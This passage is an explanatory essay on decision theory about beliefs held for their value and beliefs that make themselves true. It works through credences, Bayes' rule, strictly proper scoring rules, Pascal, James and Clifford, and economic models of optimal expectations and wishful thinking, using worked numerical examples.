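# Beliefs held for their value and beliefs that make themselves true: how a decision-theoretic agent should form, update and test them

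## Credence, utility and why they are normally kept apart

Decision theory studies how an agent (usually a person, but possibly anything that can deliberate and act) should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The theory uses one set of numbers for how likely the agent thinks various possibilities are and another for how much the agent wants them. In the standard version, the agent bases the likelihoods on evidence, and its wants play no part until it has something to choose.

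That arrangement suits most decisions, because most facts do not depend on what anybody thinks about them, but it works badly for some agents. A patient may have a calmer week if he expects good results from the hospital, so the expectation is worth something to him whether or not it is correct. A jumper who trusts her legs may jump further than one who doubts them, so her belief that she will get across helps her do so. What such people should believe, and how they should revise and check their beliefs, is a question for philosophers, economists and game theorists, who can discuss it using the ordinary tools of decision theory.

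### A small decision in numbers

A walker finds a mushroom. It could be a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which is poisonous, and she cannot tell which. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of course notes on decision theory, works through the case with these numbers:

| | Paddy straw (0.8) | Death cap (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Leave it | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

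The rows are the acts open to the walker. The columns are the states, the facts outside her control that determine what each act leads to. Her *credence* in a state is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). She thinks the mushroom must be one or the other, so her two credences add to 1. The numbers in the cells are *utilities*, which measure how good each outcome is for her.

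The *expected utility* of an act is an average in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to the agent's credence in the state that would bring it about:

Eat: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

Leave: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

The standard rule is that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The walker should therefore leave the mushroom alone, even though eating it would most probably turn out fine. With these utilities, eating is the better choice only if her credence is above 99/101, or about 0.98.

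In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers whatever motivates the agent, not just pleasure or self-interest. One of its examples is a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. So an agent's wish to feel hopeful, or to know the truth however grim, counts towards her utilities just as a wish for dinner does.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose the walker shows her mushroom to a neighbour who knows fungi. He recognises 95 in every 100 paddy straws, and mistakes 5 in every 100 death caps for paddy straws. He looks at her mushroom and says it is a paddy straw.

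Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds, gives the walker's new credence. Her old odds that the mushroom was a paddy straw were 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The neighbour's verdict is 19 times as likely if the mushroom is a paddy straw as if it is a death cap (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Multiplying 4 by 19 gives new odds of 76 to 1, which is a credence of 76/77, or about 0.987.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the same rule in another form, called *conditionalization*. After an agent learns evidence E, her credence in X should equal her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E. For the walker, this is 0.76 ÷ 0.77, which gives the same answer as before.

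Her credence has passed 0.98. Eating has an expected utility of about −0.31, which is higher than −1, so she should eat. The utility of −100 for death helped determine the credence she needed before eating, but she did not use it to calculate her actual credence.

### A score that rewards honesty

A credence is more *accurate* the closer it is to the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. One popular measure, based on squared error, gives a credence x in a proposition a score of −(1 − x)² if the proposition is true and −x² if it is false, so the best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1.

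Take a forecaster whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7, and who can report any number x she likes. By her own lights her expected score is

−0.7(1 − x)² − 0.3x²

which multiplies out to −(x − 0.7)² − 0.21. The squared term can only hurt her, and it vanishes when x is 0.7. If she reports 0.7 she expects −0.21. If she reports 0.9 she expects −0.25, and if she claims to be certain she expects −0.30.

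If the penalty were instead the plain distance from the truth, she would expect to lose 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x, and would do best to claim certainty. A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a measure under which an agent gets her best expected score only by reporting her real credence. Squared error is strictly proper, and the philosopher James Joyce has argued that every legitimate measure of accuracy must be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, under an improper measure an agent with a certain credence would expect some rival credence to score at least as well, even though there could be evidence to which her own credence was the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

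The forecaster's calculation assumes that the 0.7 stays fixed as x varies. If a higher report caused rain, the figures would be wrong.

### The division of labour

The best-known version of the standard theory is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Savage separated the outcomes that an agent has desires about from the states of the world that she has beliefs about, which are uncertain to her and outside her control.

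An Encyclopedia.com article, also titled *Decision Theory*, lists the conditions this requires. The value of a consequence must not depend on which act and state produced it, and its description must include everything the agent cares about for its own sake. Acts and states must have no value except as means to consequences. Finally, the agent must not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. Under these conditions, her values affect her decision only through her desires for consequences, and her beliefs affect it only through her uncertainty about states.

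One good reason to keep credence and utility apart is that a desire can otherwise be counted twice. Suppose hunger alone raises the walker's credence that the mushroom is a paddy straw from 0.8 to 0.99, before she has met any neighbour. She then calculates that eating it has an expected utility of −0.01, so she eats. On the evidence she has, the expected utility is still −19.2. Her wish for a meal has affected her credence as well as her utilities, where it belongs.

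Savage also separated credence from utility because he wanted to infer people's credences from their choices. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain more likely. The inference fails if the size of the prize changes her view of the weather, so Savage needed an axiom to rule that out. Without it, an observer could not tell whether a choice between bets reflected what the agent expects or what she would like to expect.

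This separation is limited in two ways. First, the theory excludes only the influence of desires on credences. Beliefs may still shape desires, as when someone wants a hammer because she believes it will help her hang a picture. Second, the separation applies to credences, not to outright belief, the yes-or-no attitude of taking something to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst on which an agent should believe something outright once her credence exceeds W/(R + W), where R is how much she values believing a truth and W is how bad she considers believing a falsehood. On this account, two agents with the same credence can differ in whether they should believe, because their values differ. If both have a credence of 0.65, an agent with R = 2 and W = 3 should believe, since her threshold is 0.6, while an agent with R = 1 and W =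 2 should suspend judgement, since her threshold is about 0.67.

The requirement that states should not depend on acts is easy to break unintentionally. The Encyclopedia.com *Decision Theory* gives the example of a man who must drive home from a party. He assigns a utility of −100 to drinking and having an accident, −101 to having an accident sober, 1 to drinking and getting home safely, and 0 to getting home safely sober. Drinking comes out one point ahead whether or not there is an accident, but this doesn't show that he should drink, because drinking makes an accident more likely. If the chance of an accident is 0.05 after drinking and 0.01 without (figures made up for illustration), drinking has an expected utility of −4.05 and staying sober −1.01.

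Decision theorists fix this in two ways. In Savage's framework, the man has to define the states by something drinking cannot change, such as how badly alcohol affects his driving. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory lets him keep the natural description and use a separate probability of an accident for each act, as in the calculation above.

Both repairs were designed for acts. An ordinary decision problem does not treat having a credence as an act, so it tends to go unstated that the state must also not depend on the agent's credence in it.

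### Two ways the separation fails

A man has had a scan and must wait a week for the result. He knows that 6 in 10 patients with his symptoms get good news, but his hope of being one of them raises his credence from 0.6 to about 0.8. His credence doesn't affect what the scan shows, but expecting good news may make the week easier to live through than dreading bad news would. Economists call such present satisfaction or distress *anticipatory utility*. The higher credence may also harm him if it leads him to put off arrangements that he would need to make after bad news.

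Someone in front of a wide stream is in a milder version of an old case. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* includes a passage in which the philosopher William James imagines himself stuck in the Alps, with no escape except "a terrible leap". He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he feels confident, the confidence steadies his feet. If he thinks it sinful to act on an assumption that experience has not verified, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

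More evidence of the usual kind would not fully solve the climber's problem. Suppose he learns that he would clear the gap 9 times in 10 if confident and 4 times in 10 if doubtful. He still cannot work out how likely he is to get across, because that depends on how confident he is, and he was hoping to use the evidence to decide how confident to be.

A defender of the standard theory could reply with Savage's repair, on which the climber should assign credences to facts his mood cannot alter, such as whether he jumps better when confident. That seems right, and it lets him calculate what confidence would be worth to him, but it does not determine what credence he should have in getting across.

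Hope changes the patient's credence without changing the facts. A belief can also help make itself true when the believer gains nothing from holding it. An insomniac goes to bed convinced that she will sleep badly, and the worry keeps her awake, though she would gladly be rid of the belief. Both effects occur together if James's climber talks himself into confidence because he wants to live, and that confidence then helps him make the leap.

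### Beliefs that are easy to confuse

It helps to distinguish beliefs held because they are pleasant or useful, beliefs that make themselves true, and false beliefs that are never tested. They can look much the same, since in each case nothing seems to change the person's mind.

The patient's belief differs from an ordinary one in the reason he holds it. If he stopped caring about the result, his credence would drop back to 0.6. The belief may be true or false, and ordinary evidence, such as the hospital's call at the end of the week, can still correct it.

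The problem with the insomniac's belief is its effect on her sleep. She would have slept better if she had expected to. Her prediction was correct, and each morning she has new evidence of that, so examining the evidence more carefully would not help her.

Another walker is convinced that every mushroom in her local wood is poisonous. She is wrong, but she never picks one and so never finds out. The belief gives her no pleasure and has no effect on the mushrooms. She keeps it only because her choices produce no evidence against it.

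The walker and the insomniac are the easiest pair to confuse, because neither has seen any evidence against her belief. But the insomniac has a long record of bad nights, while the walker has no record at all. An afternoon in the wood with a neighbour who knows fungi would be enough to change the walker's mind. If the same neighbour watched the insomniac every night for a month, the neighbour would have to agree with her.

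## Stating what a belief is worth

The patient waiting for his scan result has evidence that supports a credence of 0.6, but hope has raised his actual credence to about 0.8. Whether 0.8 is a better credence for him to have depends on what makes a credence good to have. Philosophers debated this question in the case of religious belief long before anyone wrote down a formula for it.

### Pascal, James and Clifford

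Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, treated belief in God as a bet. As James paraphrases the argument in *The Will to Believe*, a person must either believe or not, and reason cannot settle which is right. The believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses at most something finite if God does not. An infinite gain multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so believing has the higher expected utility whether the credence in God is 0.5 or one in a million.

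Most beliefs are valuable because of the acts they lead to, but in Pascal's wager the believer is rewarded for believing. Pascal advised people who could not believe at will to go to mass and take holy water, and said that belief would follow.

James disliked the argument. He suspected that God would enjoy withholding the reward from people who believed for the sake of it. He also imagined the Mahdi, a redeemer in Islamic tradition, writing to the audience with a similar offer. It would not move them, because the hypothesis was "dead" to them. An agent who gives both offers some credence has an infinite payoff on each side, so it can't use expected utility to choose between them, as it could if the rewards were finite.

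James's own defence of faith is narrower. He calls a choice between two hypotheses a genuine option if both seem like real possibilities, the choice is unavoidable, and it is momentous (a unique opportunity, for example). When the intellect cannot decide a genuine option, he thinks our "passional nature" must, because leaving the question open is also a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth. The walker could not use this defence to justify believing that her mushroom is safe, since her neighbour can look at it.

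The opposing rule comes from *The Ethics of Belief*, by the Victorian mathematician Clifford. He describes a shipowner with an old vessel full of emigrants. The owner has doubts about the ship, but repairs would be expensive, and he talks himself into sincerely believing it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had made every voyage safely, because he had no right to the belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

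Much of Clifford's argument is nevertheless about the value of beliefs. He says that beliefs guide actions that affect other people, that believing carelessly makes a person credulous, and that a credulous person's friends learn to tell him what he wants to hear. These harms support a strong general policy better than a rule without exceptions, since Clifford admits that a particular careless belief may do no great harm. Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, notes another objection philosophers have raised, that following the rule strictly leads to one demand for evidence after another, ending in questions nobody can answer, such as what evidence we have that our senses are reliable. Zamulinski, in *The Cliffordian Virtue*, defends the more modest position that being disposed to try to follow the rule is a virtue.

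Part of the disagreement fits the previous section's account of outright belief, where R is the value of believing a truth and W is the badness of believing a falsehood. Clifford's caution resembles a high W, while James also worries about losing R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a belief about the fundamental theory of physics has R = 10 and W = 20, and a belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park has R = 1 and W = 2. The first question matters ten times as much, but the threshold for believing is 2/3 in both cases, so caring more about a question doesn't by itself change how much evidence belief requires.

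R and W only measure the value of being right or wrong, so they leave out the patient's comfort. A more general method is to specify how good it is to have a credence q if the proposition is true, T(q), and how good it is if the proposition is false, F(q). If the chance that it is true is p, and holding the credence does not affect that chance, the expected value of the credence is

pT(q) + (1 − p)F(q)

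The remaining task is to say what goes into T and F.

### Better decisions

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. A seller draws the price t at random, with all prices from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a forecaster buys if her credence q is at least t. If the true chance of rain is p, a ticket at price t earns her p − t on average. Her expected profit, over all the prices at which she buys, is

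∫₀^q (p − t) dt = pq − q²/2

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p²/2. Having any other credence costs her the difference:

p²/2 − (pq − q²/2) = (q − p)²/2

For example, let p be 0.7. If her credence is 0.9, she also buys tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.9. She overpays for these by 0.1 on average, and a fifth of all prices fall in this range, so the mistake costs her 0.02 on average. If her credence is 0.5, she misses the bargains between 0.5 and 0.7, which costs her the same amount. She does best with the honest credence of 0.7, even if she only cares about money.

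*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) measures the loss against what she would have done if she had known whether it would rain. This adds p(1 − p)/2 to the formula, or 0.105 in the example. The added term is the loss from not knowing the outcome, and it does not depend on q. The total is half the expected squared-error penalty from the previous section.

Tickets may seem a long way from ordinary decisions, but Levinstein shows how to turn one into the other. His character Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella:

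| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | −1 | −2 |
| Leave it | −4 | 0 |

Suppose an agent loses 3 units of utility if she leaves her umbrella behind and it rains, and 2 if she carries it and it doesn't. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. To see this as a bet, divide both losses by their sum, 5. The results match the losses on a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and has a price of 2/5. She loses 3/5 by not buying the ticket if it rains, and 2/5 by buying it if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella is therefore like buying five of these tickets. The same conversion works for any choice between two options where one is better if a proposition is true and the other is better if it is false.

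### Schervish's theorem

Real decisions do not come with evenly spread prices. Let m(t) stand for how likely the agent is to face a decision with cutoff t, multiplied by how much she expects to be at stake in it. Her expected losses are then

if the proposition is true: L₁(q) = ∫_q^1 (1 − t) m(t) dt

if the proposition is false: L₀(q) = ∫₀^q t m(t) dt

She accepts the bets whose cutoffs lie below her credence and turns down those whose cutoffs lie above it. Her mistakes are the bets she turned down if the proposition is true, and the bets she accepted if it is false.

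The statistician Schervish found the general connection between scoring rules and choices between two options in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). In Levinstein's version of the theorem, the two losses above always form a proper scoring rule, which means that no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, though others may equal it. The rule is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere. With some generalisation, the same construction produces every proper scoring rule apart from a few uninteresting ones.

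Honesty does best because the expected loss, pL₁(q) + (1 − p)L₀(q), is lowest at q = p. Its slope as q increases is (q − p)m(q). Below p the slope is negative, or zero where m is zero, so raising q helps or makes no difference. Above p the slope is positive or zero, so raising q further never helps. The function m affects how steep the slope is, but not where it changes sign.

A constant m gives squared error. Setting m to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score. This score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Levinstein thinks something like it suits a homeowner's credence in a fire, because the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 affects how much insurance is worth buying. For rain he prefers a score that puts more weight on the middle of the range, since few people's plans depend on whether the chance is above or below 0.05.

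If the walker considers death ten times as bad as before, the stakes of eating the mushroom rise, and so does the credence she needs before she should eat it. Both changes affect m, but her best credence is still 0.8. If better decisions are the only source of value, an agent who chooses credences for their value has the same credences as one who follows the evidence. The two can differ only if T or F includes another source of value.

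Values can still affect which evidence an agent looks for. In one of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team won, which would rise to 0.75 if she learned that Jake pitched and fall to 0.25 if she learned that he didn't. She can either find out who pitched or take a one-in-five chance of learning the result. Under squared error, her expected penalty is 0.1875 with the first option and 0.2 with the second, so she should find out who pitched. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 0.56 with the first and 0.55 with the second, so she should try for the result. The decisions she expects to make determine which score is right for her, and so which inquiry is better.

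The theorem allows different credences to be equally good when m is zero over part of the range. If the walker will only ever use her credence to decide about the mushroom, 0.8 and 0.3 are equally good, because she leaves it alone either way. Levinstein gets strict propriety by assuming that the agent cannot rule out any cutoff, which is reasonable for someone broadly uncertain about her future. But people can sometimes rule out many cutoffs, and then a credence can be wrong without making their decisions any worse.

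### Accuracy for its own sake

Someone may want to be right about the early universe without expecting any decision to depend on it. Many epistemologists treat accuracy as valuable in itself, and some hold that it is the only thing that makes a credence epistemically good.

They also need strictly proper scoring rules. Plain distance from the truth can even give a better score to credences that cannot all be right. In Levinstein's example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total error of 4/3, while a person with a credence of 0 in each has a total error of only 1, despite being certain that the ball will be none of the three colours.

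Levinstein doubts that the idea of accuracy alone is enough to rule out plain distance from the truth as a score, or to choose between the many scoring rules that remain. Basing the score on decisions does both, but it makes accuracy worth very little when no decision depends on it. People who value truth for its own sake will think this is a mistake. The disagreement doesn't affect which credence is best here, because under a strictly proper score both sides favour the one that matches the chance.

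### Comfort, effort, other people and rewards

Levinstein makes two assumptions that matter for the patient and for James's climber. He assumes that agents don't value their beliefs directly, so for simplicity he leaves out such things as the pleasure of being confident that your colleagues are fond of you. He also assumes that credences don't affect the chances of the events they are about.

Anticipatory utility violates the first assumption. If the patient's week gets better the more he expects good news, a higher credence raises both T and F. The loss from worse decisions is very small near the honest credence (an error of 0.01 loses only 0.00005 in the ticket example), so modest comfort makes some exaggeration worthwhile. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker modeled this trade-off.

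Beliefs can also motivate. A student who overestimates her talent may study longer and learn more, even if she never becomes as talented as she thinks. That benefit is another term in T and F. The climber's confidence is harder to handle because it changes his chance of getting across, so p is no longer fixed.

A belief's effects on other people can be good or bad. Clifford's shipowner, believing his ship was safe, avoided a repair bill, watched it leave without worry, and collected the insurance money. His belief was worth having if only his own interests count, but it looks terrible once the passengers are included. Confidence can also help others, as when a calm captain steadies a frightened crew. But the crew responds only to how the captain looks and sounds, so believing that the ship is safe adds little if she can appear calm without it.

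Finally, someone may attach a reward to the belief itself, as in Pascal's wager. Suppose a millionaire pays £1,000 to anyone with a credence of at least 0.9 that the number of stars is even. T and F both jump at 0.9, even though the believer never has to act on her belief.

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) combines all these incentives in a model of how people form beliefs. An unconscious first stage uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hypothesis is. The second stage assigns a value to accepting each hypothesis if it is true and if it is false, and the person consciously believes the hypothesis with the higher expected value. In the paper's example, the first stage gives the hypothesis that the climate has been changing dramatically a probability of 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the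 opposite view is worth 2, the person believes the hypothesis even though the first stage gave it a probability of only 0.2.

The model is a theoretical proposal, and psychologists still disagree about how much motivation affects belief. The model also risks the double counting that led the hungry walker to eat her mushroom. Rigoli imagines an oil executive who, if he accepted climate change and it were false, would lose profitable business by giving it up. But an ordinary agent would already consider that loss when deciding whether to give up the business. The loss gives the executive an additional reason to avoid the belief only if believing would commit him to acting in a way he could not otherwise prevent.

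### Different numbers for the same choices

An agent may also appear to weight his credences by utility only because of how someone has described him. In Jeffrey's theory, which he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the agent has credences and utilities for all propositions, including those about his own acts. The same preferences can sometimes be described by more than one pair of credences and utilities.

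Let P(A) be the agent's credence in A and V(A) its utility, on a scale where the overall average utility is zero. For a constant c, define

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cV(A))

V′(A) = V(A)/(1 + cV(A))

If 1 + cV(A) is positive for every proposition A, the new pair ranks propositions in the same order as the old one. If c is also positive, the new credences are higher for good things and lower for bad ones.

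Suppose the patient can make arrangements in case of bad news or simply wait, and is equally likely to do either. With made-up utilities and c = 1/6, the numbers are:

| | Old credence | Old utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange, good news | 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Arrange, bad news | 0.20 | −1.2 | 0.16 | −1.5 |
| Wait, good news | 0.30 | 3 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Wait, bad news | 0.20 | −4.8 | 0.04 | −24 |

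His total credence in good news has gone from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes him look hopeful, but bad news now has a much lower utility for him. These changes cancel out, so credence times utility is the same as before in every row, apart from rounding. Making arrangements is the better act under both descriptions, with an expected utility of 0.12 against −0.12 under the old one and about the same figures under the new one.

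A patient who really raised his credence to 0.8 and kept his old utilities would wait instead, because waiting would have an expected utility of 1.44 and making arrangements would have 0.56.

The online post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* describes a related observation by Vladimir Nesov. The same preferences can be represented by two probability functions instead of a probability function and a utility function, and the two can be mixed until it is unclear which one represents beliefs. The post asks why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values the way they do. Someone in the discussion below it suggests that the usual division makes communication easier, because people who start from the same credences can trust each other's conclusions without going through all the evidence again.

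Some of the alternative descriptions can also be ruled out. In the table, the new credence in good news is about 0.69 if the patient makes arrangements and 0.92 if he waits. Anyone who knows that the arrangements don't affect the scan, and requires the patient's credences to reflect this, can reject the new numbers. In Jeffrey's theory, the credences are also unique if utilities are unbounded both above and below, because then 1 + cV(A) stays positive for every A only if c is zero. Still, anyone who claims that an agent has utility-weighted credences needs evidence that the ordinary description cannot explain, such as a different choice or an overconfident forecast for a stranger.

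### Whether a benefit is a reason to believe

Many philosophers would object to adding up a belief's benefits. They would say that the millionaire's £1,000 is the wrong kind of reason for believing that the number of stars is even. It may be a reason to want the belief, or to visit a hypnotist, but on this view only evidence can be a reason for belief, because only evidence bears on whether the belief is true.

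The objection fits the way belief seems to work. James himself says that nobody can believe by an effort of will that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, or that two one-dollar bills make a hundred dollars. In his 1973 essay "Deciding to Believe", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this limit comes from what belief is, not just from human psychology. To believe something is to regard it as true, but someone who could acquire beliefs at will would know that she could acquire them whether or not they were true. Williams thought that she could not, in full awareness, regard what she had acquired as a belief.

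That argument is about acquiring beliefs directly. Pascal never claimed that anyone could acquire them that way, which is why he recommended masses and holy water. Pragmatists, who think benefits can be reasons for belief, can compare believing with falling asleep. Nobody can fall asleep just by deciding to, but an early start is still a good reason to be asleep by eleven, and people know how to make sleep more likely. Pragmatists can add James's point that suspending judgement also has consequences, so an agent cannot avoid the question by refusing to answer it.

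If evidentialists accept that a belief's benefits are reasons to cause it, much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call those benefits. Whatever they are called, the calculated value of a credence is the same, and so is the advice about whether to cause it.

It is still difficult to say which credence the agent should use for the calculation. The patient uses a credence of 0.6 to work out that 0.8 would be better for him. If 0.8 then becomes his credence, he should think he used the wrong number, and repeating the calculation could push him higher still. If he goes on using 0.6 for his bets and plans, it is doubtful that 0.8 is his credence rather than a mood. Rigoli's model avoids this problem by keeping the first number unconscious, and Pascal's method avoids it by changing the believer slowly, until he no longer relies on the original calculation. The problem is less serious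 for beliefs that make themselves true, since the evidence may support such a belief by the time the agent has it.

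## Calculating the best credence when belief cannot change the facts

Economists have three main models of how credences respond to what people want. Each deals differently with the patient's problem, which is that he calculates with a credence he would then give up. In all three models, the agent's credence does not affect the event it is about.

### Weighing hope against mistakes

Let w be how much anticipatory utility the patient gets from each unit of credence in good news. Suppose also that his decisions resemble the forecaster's ticket purchases, so that a credence of q costs him (q − p)²/2 when the chance is p. Leaving out anything that does not depend on q, the credence is worth

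wq − (q − p)²/2

The slope of this with respect to q is w − (q − p), which is zero at q = p + w. The best credence is therefore p + w, or 1 if p + w is above 1. If p = 0.5 and w = 0.1, he should have a credence of 0.6. Compared with a credence of 0.5, this gains him 0.01 in anticipation and loses him 0.005 in decisions.

Some exaggeration is worthwhile however small w is. Raising the credence by d gains wd and loses d²/2, so halving d halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. With w = 0.1, the gain and loss are equal when d is 0.2, and beyond that he would be better off with an accurate credence.

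In the scan example, p is 0.6, so if w is 0.2, the best credence is 0.8. If mistakes are four times as bad for him, perhaps because his family depends on his arrangements, the best credence falls to 0.65.

Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) applies this trade-off to a whole life. In each period, an agent's happiness depends on what she remembers, experiences and expects. She always does what is best given her credences. Her best credences are those that give her the highest average happiness over all periods, with the average calculated from the true chances. She must give zero credence to anything impossible, so she can't look forward to winning a lottery without a ticket.

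The agent never sees the true chances. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the choice of credences as unconscious, which avoids the patient's problem but means he could not knowingly follow the model as advice. In the main version of the model, his credences are set once, and he then updates them by Bayes' rule.

### Investing and saving with the best credences

Brunnermeier and Parker first consider an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset has the higher expected return, an investor with accurate credences buys some of it. An investor with the best credences either buys more or bets against it, and is optimistic about whichever position she takes.

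The agent may even buy an asset that loses money on average, if it has a small chance of a very large gain. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, lets her look forward to a fortune. Betting against the ticket gives her little to hope for, because the chance of the jackpot is already close to zero and she cannot lower her credence in it much further.

People with the same tastes and evidence can also disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a share has a 0.75 chance of doing well. At the price where the market balances, 78% of investors have a credence of about 0.82 that it will do well, and they buy it. The other 22% have a credence of about 0.38 and bet against it. Nobody has a credence of 0.75, and both groups are equally well off by the model's measure of happiness.

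In another example, about saving, the agent's income varies randomly, but she overestimates her future income and feels certain of it. She therefore spends too much when she is young, and on average her spending falls as her income turns out lower than she expected. She may also refuse fair insurance against changes in her income. But if those changes are large enough, her best credences become realistic enough for her to accept the insurance.

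### Paying a cost for leaving the evidence

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, point out that it is hard to model someone who repeatedly uses accurate credences to choose her beliefs and optimistic ones to choose her actions. In their model, the agent evaluates everything with the credences she actually has, but moving them away from the evidence takes mental effort.

Let μ(s) be the credence in state s that the evidence supports, and q(s) the credence she has. The cost is 1/θ times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of q from μ, which is

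D(q, μ) = Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/μ(s))

where Σ means adding up over all the states and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two sets of credences match. If the evidence supports 0.5 for each of two states, a credence of 0.6 in one of them has a divergence of about 0.02, and a credence of 0.9 has a divergence of about 0.37. The idea is that experience would contradict the second credence much more obviously. A higher θ means that she finds it easier to persuade herself.

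For a given act, she chooses the credences that maximize

Σ q(s)u(s) − (1/θ)D(q, μ)

where u(s) is her utility in state s. At the maximum, she cannot gain by moving a little credence from one state to another. A little more credence in state s changes the total at a rate of

u(s) − (1/θ) ln(q(s)/μ(s)) − 1/θ

This rate must be the same for every state. The last term already is, so the rest must equal some constant V:

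u(s) − (1/θ) ln(q(s)/μ(s)) = V

Solving for q(s) gives

q(s) = μ(s) exp(θu(s)) / exp(θV)

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The credences must add to 1, so exp(θV) is the sum of μ(s) exp(θu(s)) over all the states. In short, q(s) is proportional to μ(s) exp(θu(s)).

This formula, called the exponential tilt, multiplies the odds of a good state against a bad one by exp(θ × the difference in utility). If θ is 1 and good news has 1 more unit of utility than bad news, the patient's odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 4.1 to 1, and his credence rises from 0.6 to about 0.80. The same tilt would raise a credence of 0.01 only to about 0.027 and leave a credence of zero unchanged.

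Caplin and Leahy use the tilt to explain procrastination. A task has a disutility of 1 if the agent does it today. If she waits, its disutility will be 0.5 if she is free tomorrow and 2 if she is busy, and the evidence makes these equally likely. Waiting has an expected disutility of 1.25, so she should do the task today. With θ = 1, however, her credence that she will be free is 0.82, so she expects a disutility of only 0.77 from waiting. Even adding the disutility of distorting her belief, the total is about 0.99, so she waits.

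These credences are best only for how she feels now. The model leaves out the harm from later mistakes, which Caplin and Leahy accept is important. Brunnermeier and Parker include that harm but add no penalty for the distortion itself.

### Treating payoffs as evidence

Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, gets the same formula without assuming that anyone benefits from a distorted credence. He starts with four conditions on how credences may depend on payoffs, which he measures in utility:

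- Changing the payoffs never changes which events have zero credence.
- If two sets of payoffs are the same throughout an event, they give the same credences conditional on that event.
- Adding the same amount to the payoff in every state has no effect on credences.
- Small changes in payoffs have only small effects on credences.

Mayraz proves that if at least three separate events are possible, these conditions hold only when q(s) is proportional to μ(s) exp(ψu(s)) for some fixed number ψ. Roughly, the first three conditions mean that each state's credence is multiplied by a factor that depends on its payoff, and that the ratio of two states' factors depends only on the difference between their payoffs. The only continuous functions with this property are exponential.

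The payoff therefore multiplies the odds, just as evidence does. The factor is exp(ψ × the difference in payoff). With ψ = 1, a payoff difference of about 2.9 would have raised the walker's odds as much as her neighbour's verdict on the mushroom did.

A negative ψ makes the agent pessimistic. With ψ = −1 and a difference of 1 between good and bad news, the patient's credence falls from 0.6 to about 0.36. Robust control uses the same mathematics with a negative sign. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed this method for people who distrust their own model of the economy. The agent plans as if unfavourable states were more likely than her model implies, which protects her if the model is wrong.

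Mayraz also differs from Brunnermeier and Parker on how the stakes affect bias. In their model, the bias shrinks as mistakes become more harmful. In his, it depends on how much the agent wants something to be true and how uncertain she is, but not on how much the bias will harm her. Higher stakes reduce the bias only if they lead her to find better evidence.

He applies this to criminals who are optimistic about avoiding prison. Suppose the true chance of prison is 0.1, prison has a utility of −1, and ψ is 1. A criminal's credence that he will go to prison is then about 0.039, so the threat has an expected utility of about −0.039 for him. If longer sentences make prison twice as bad, his credence falls to about 0.015 and the threat's expected utility is only about −0.030. Doubling the chance of prison instead makes it about −0.084.

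This result assumes that he is already a criminal and that he can deceive himself about the chance of prison but not about how bad prison is. Mayraz admits that the model does not specify which facts people can deceive themselves about, and that the prediction depends on this.

### The effect on choices

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure utility of 0.5 and a gamble with a 45% chance of a utility of 1 and otherwise 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.45, so an agent with an accurate credence takes the sure option.

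In Caplin and Leahy's model, the value of an act, after subtracting the mental cost, is the constant V from the derivation:

V = (1/θ) ln Σ μ(s) exp(θu(s))

With θ = 1, the sure thing is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth ln(0.45e + 0.55), or about 0.57. The agent takes the gamble and then believes her chance of winning is 0.45e/(0.45e + 0.55), or about 69%. She would accept any gamble of this kind with a true chance of winning above about 38%.

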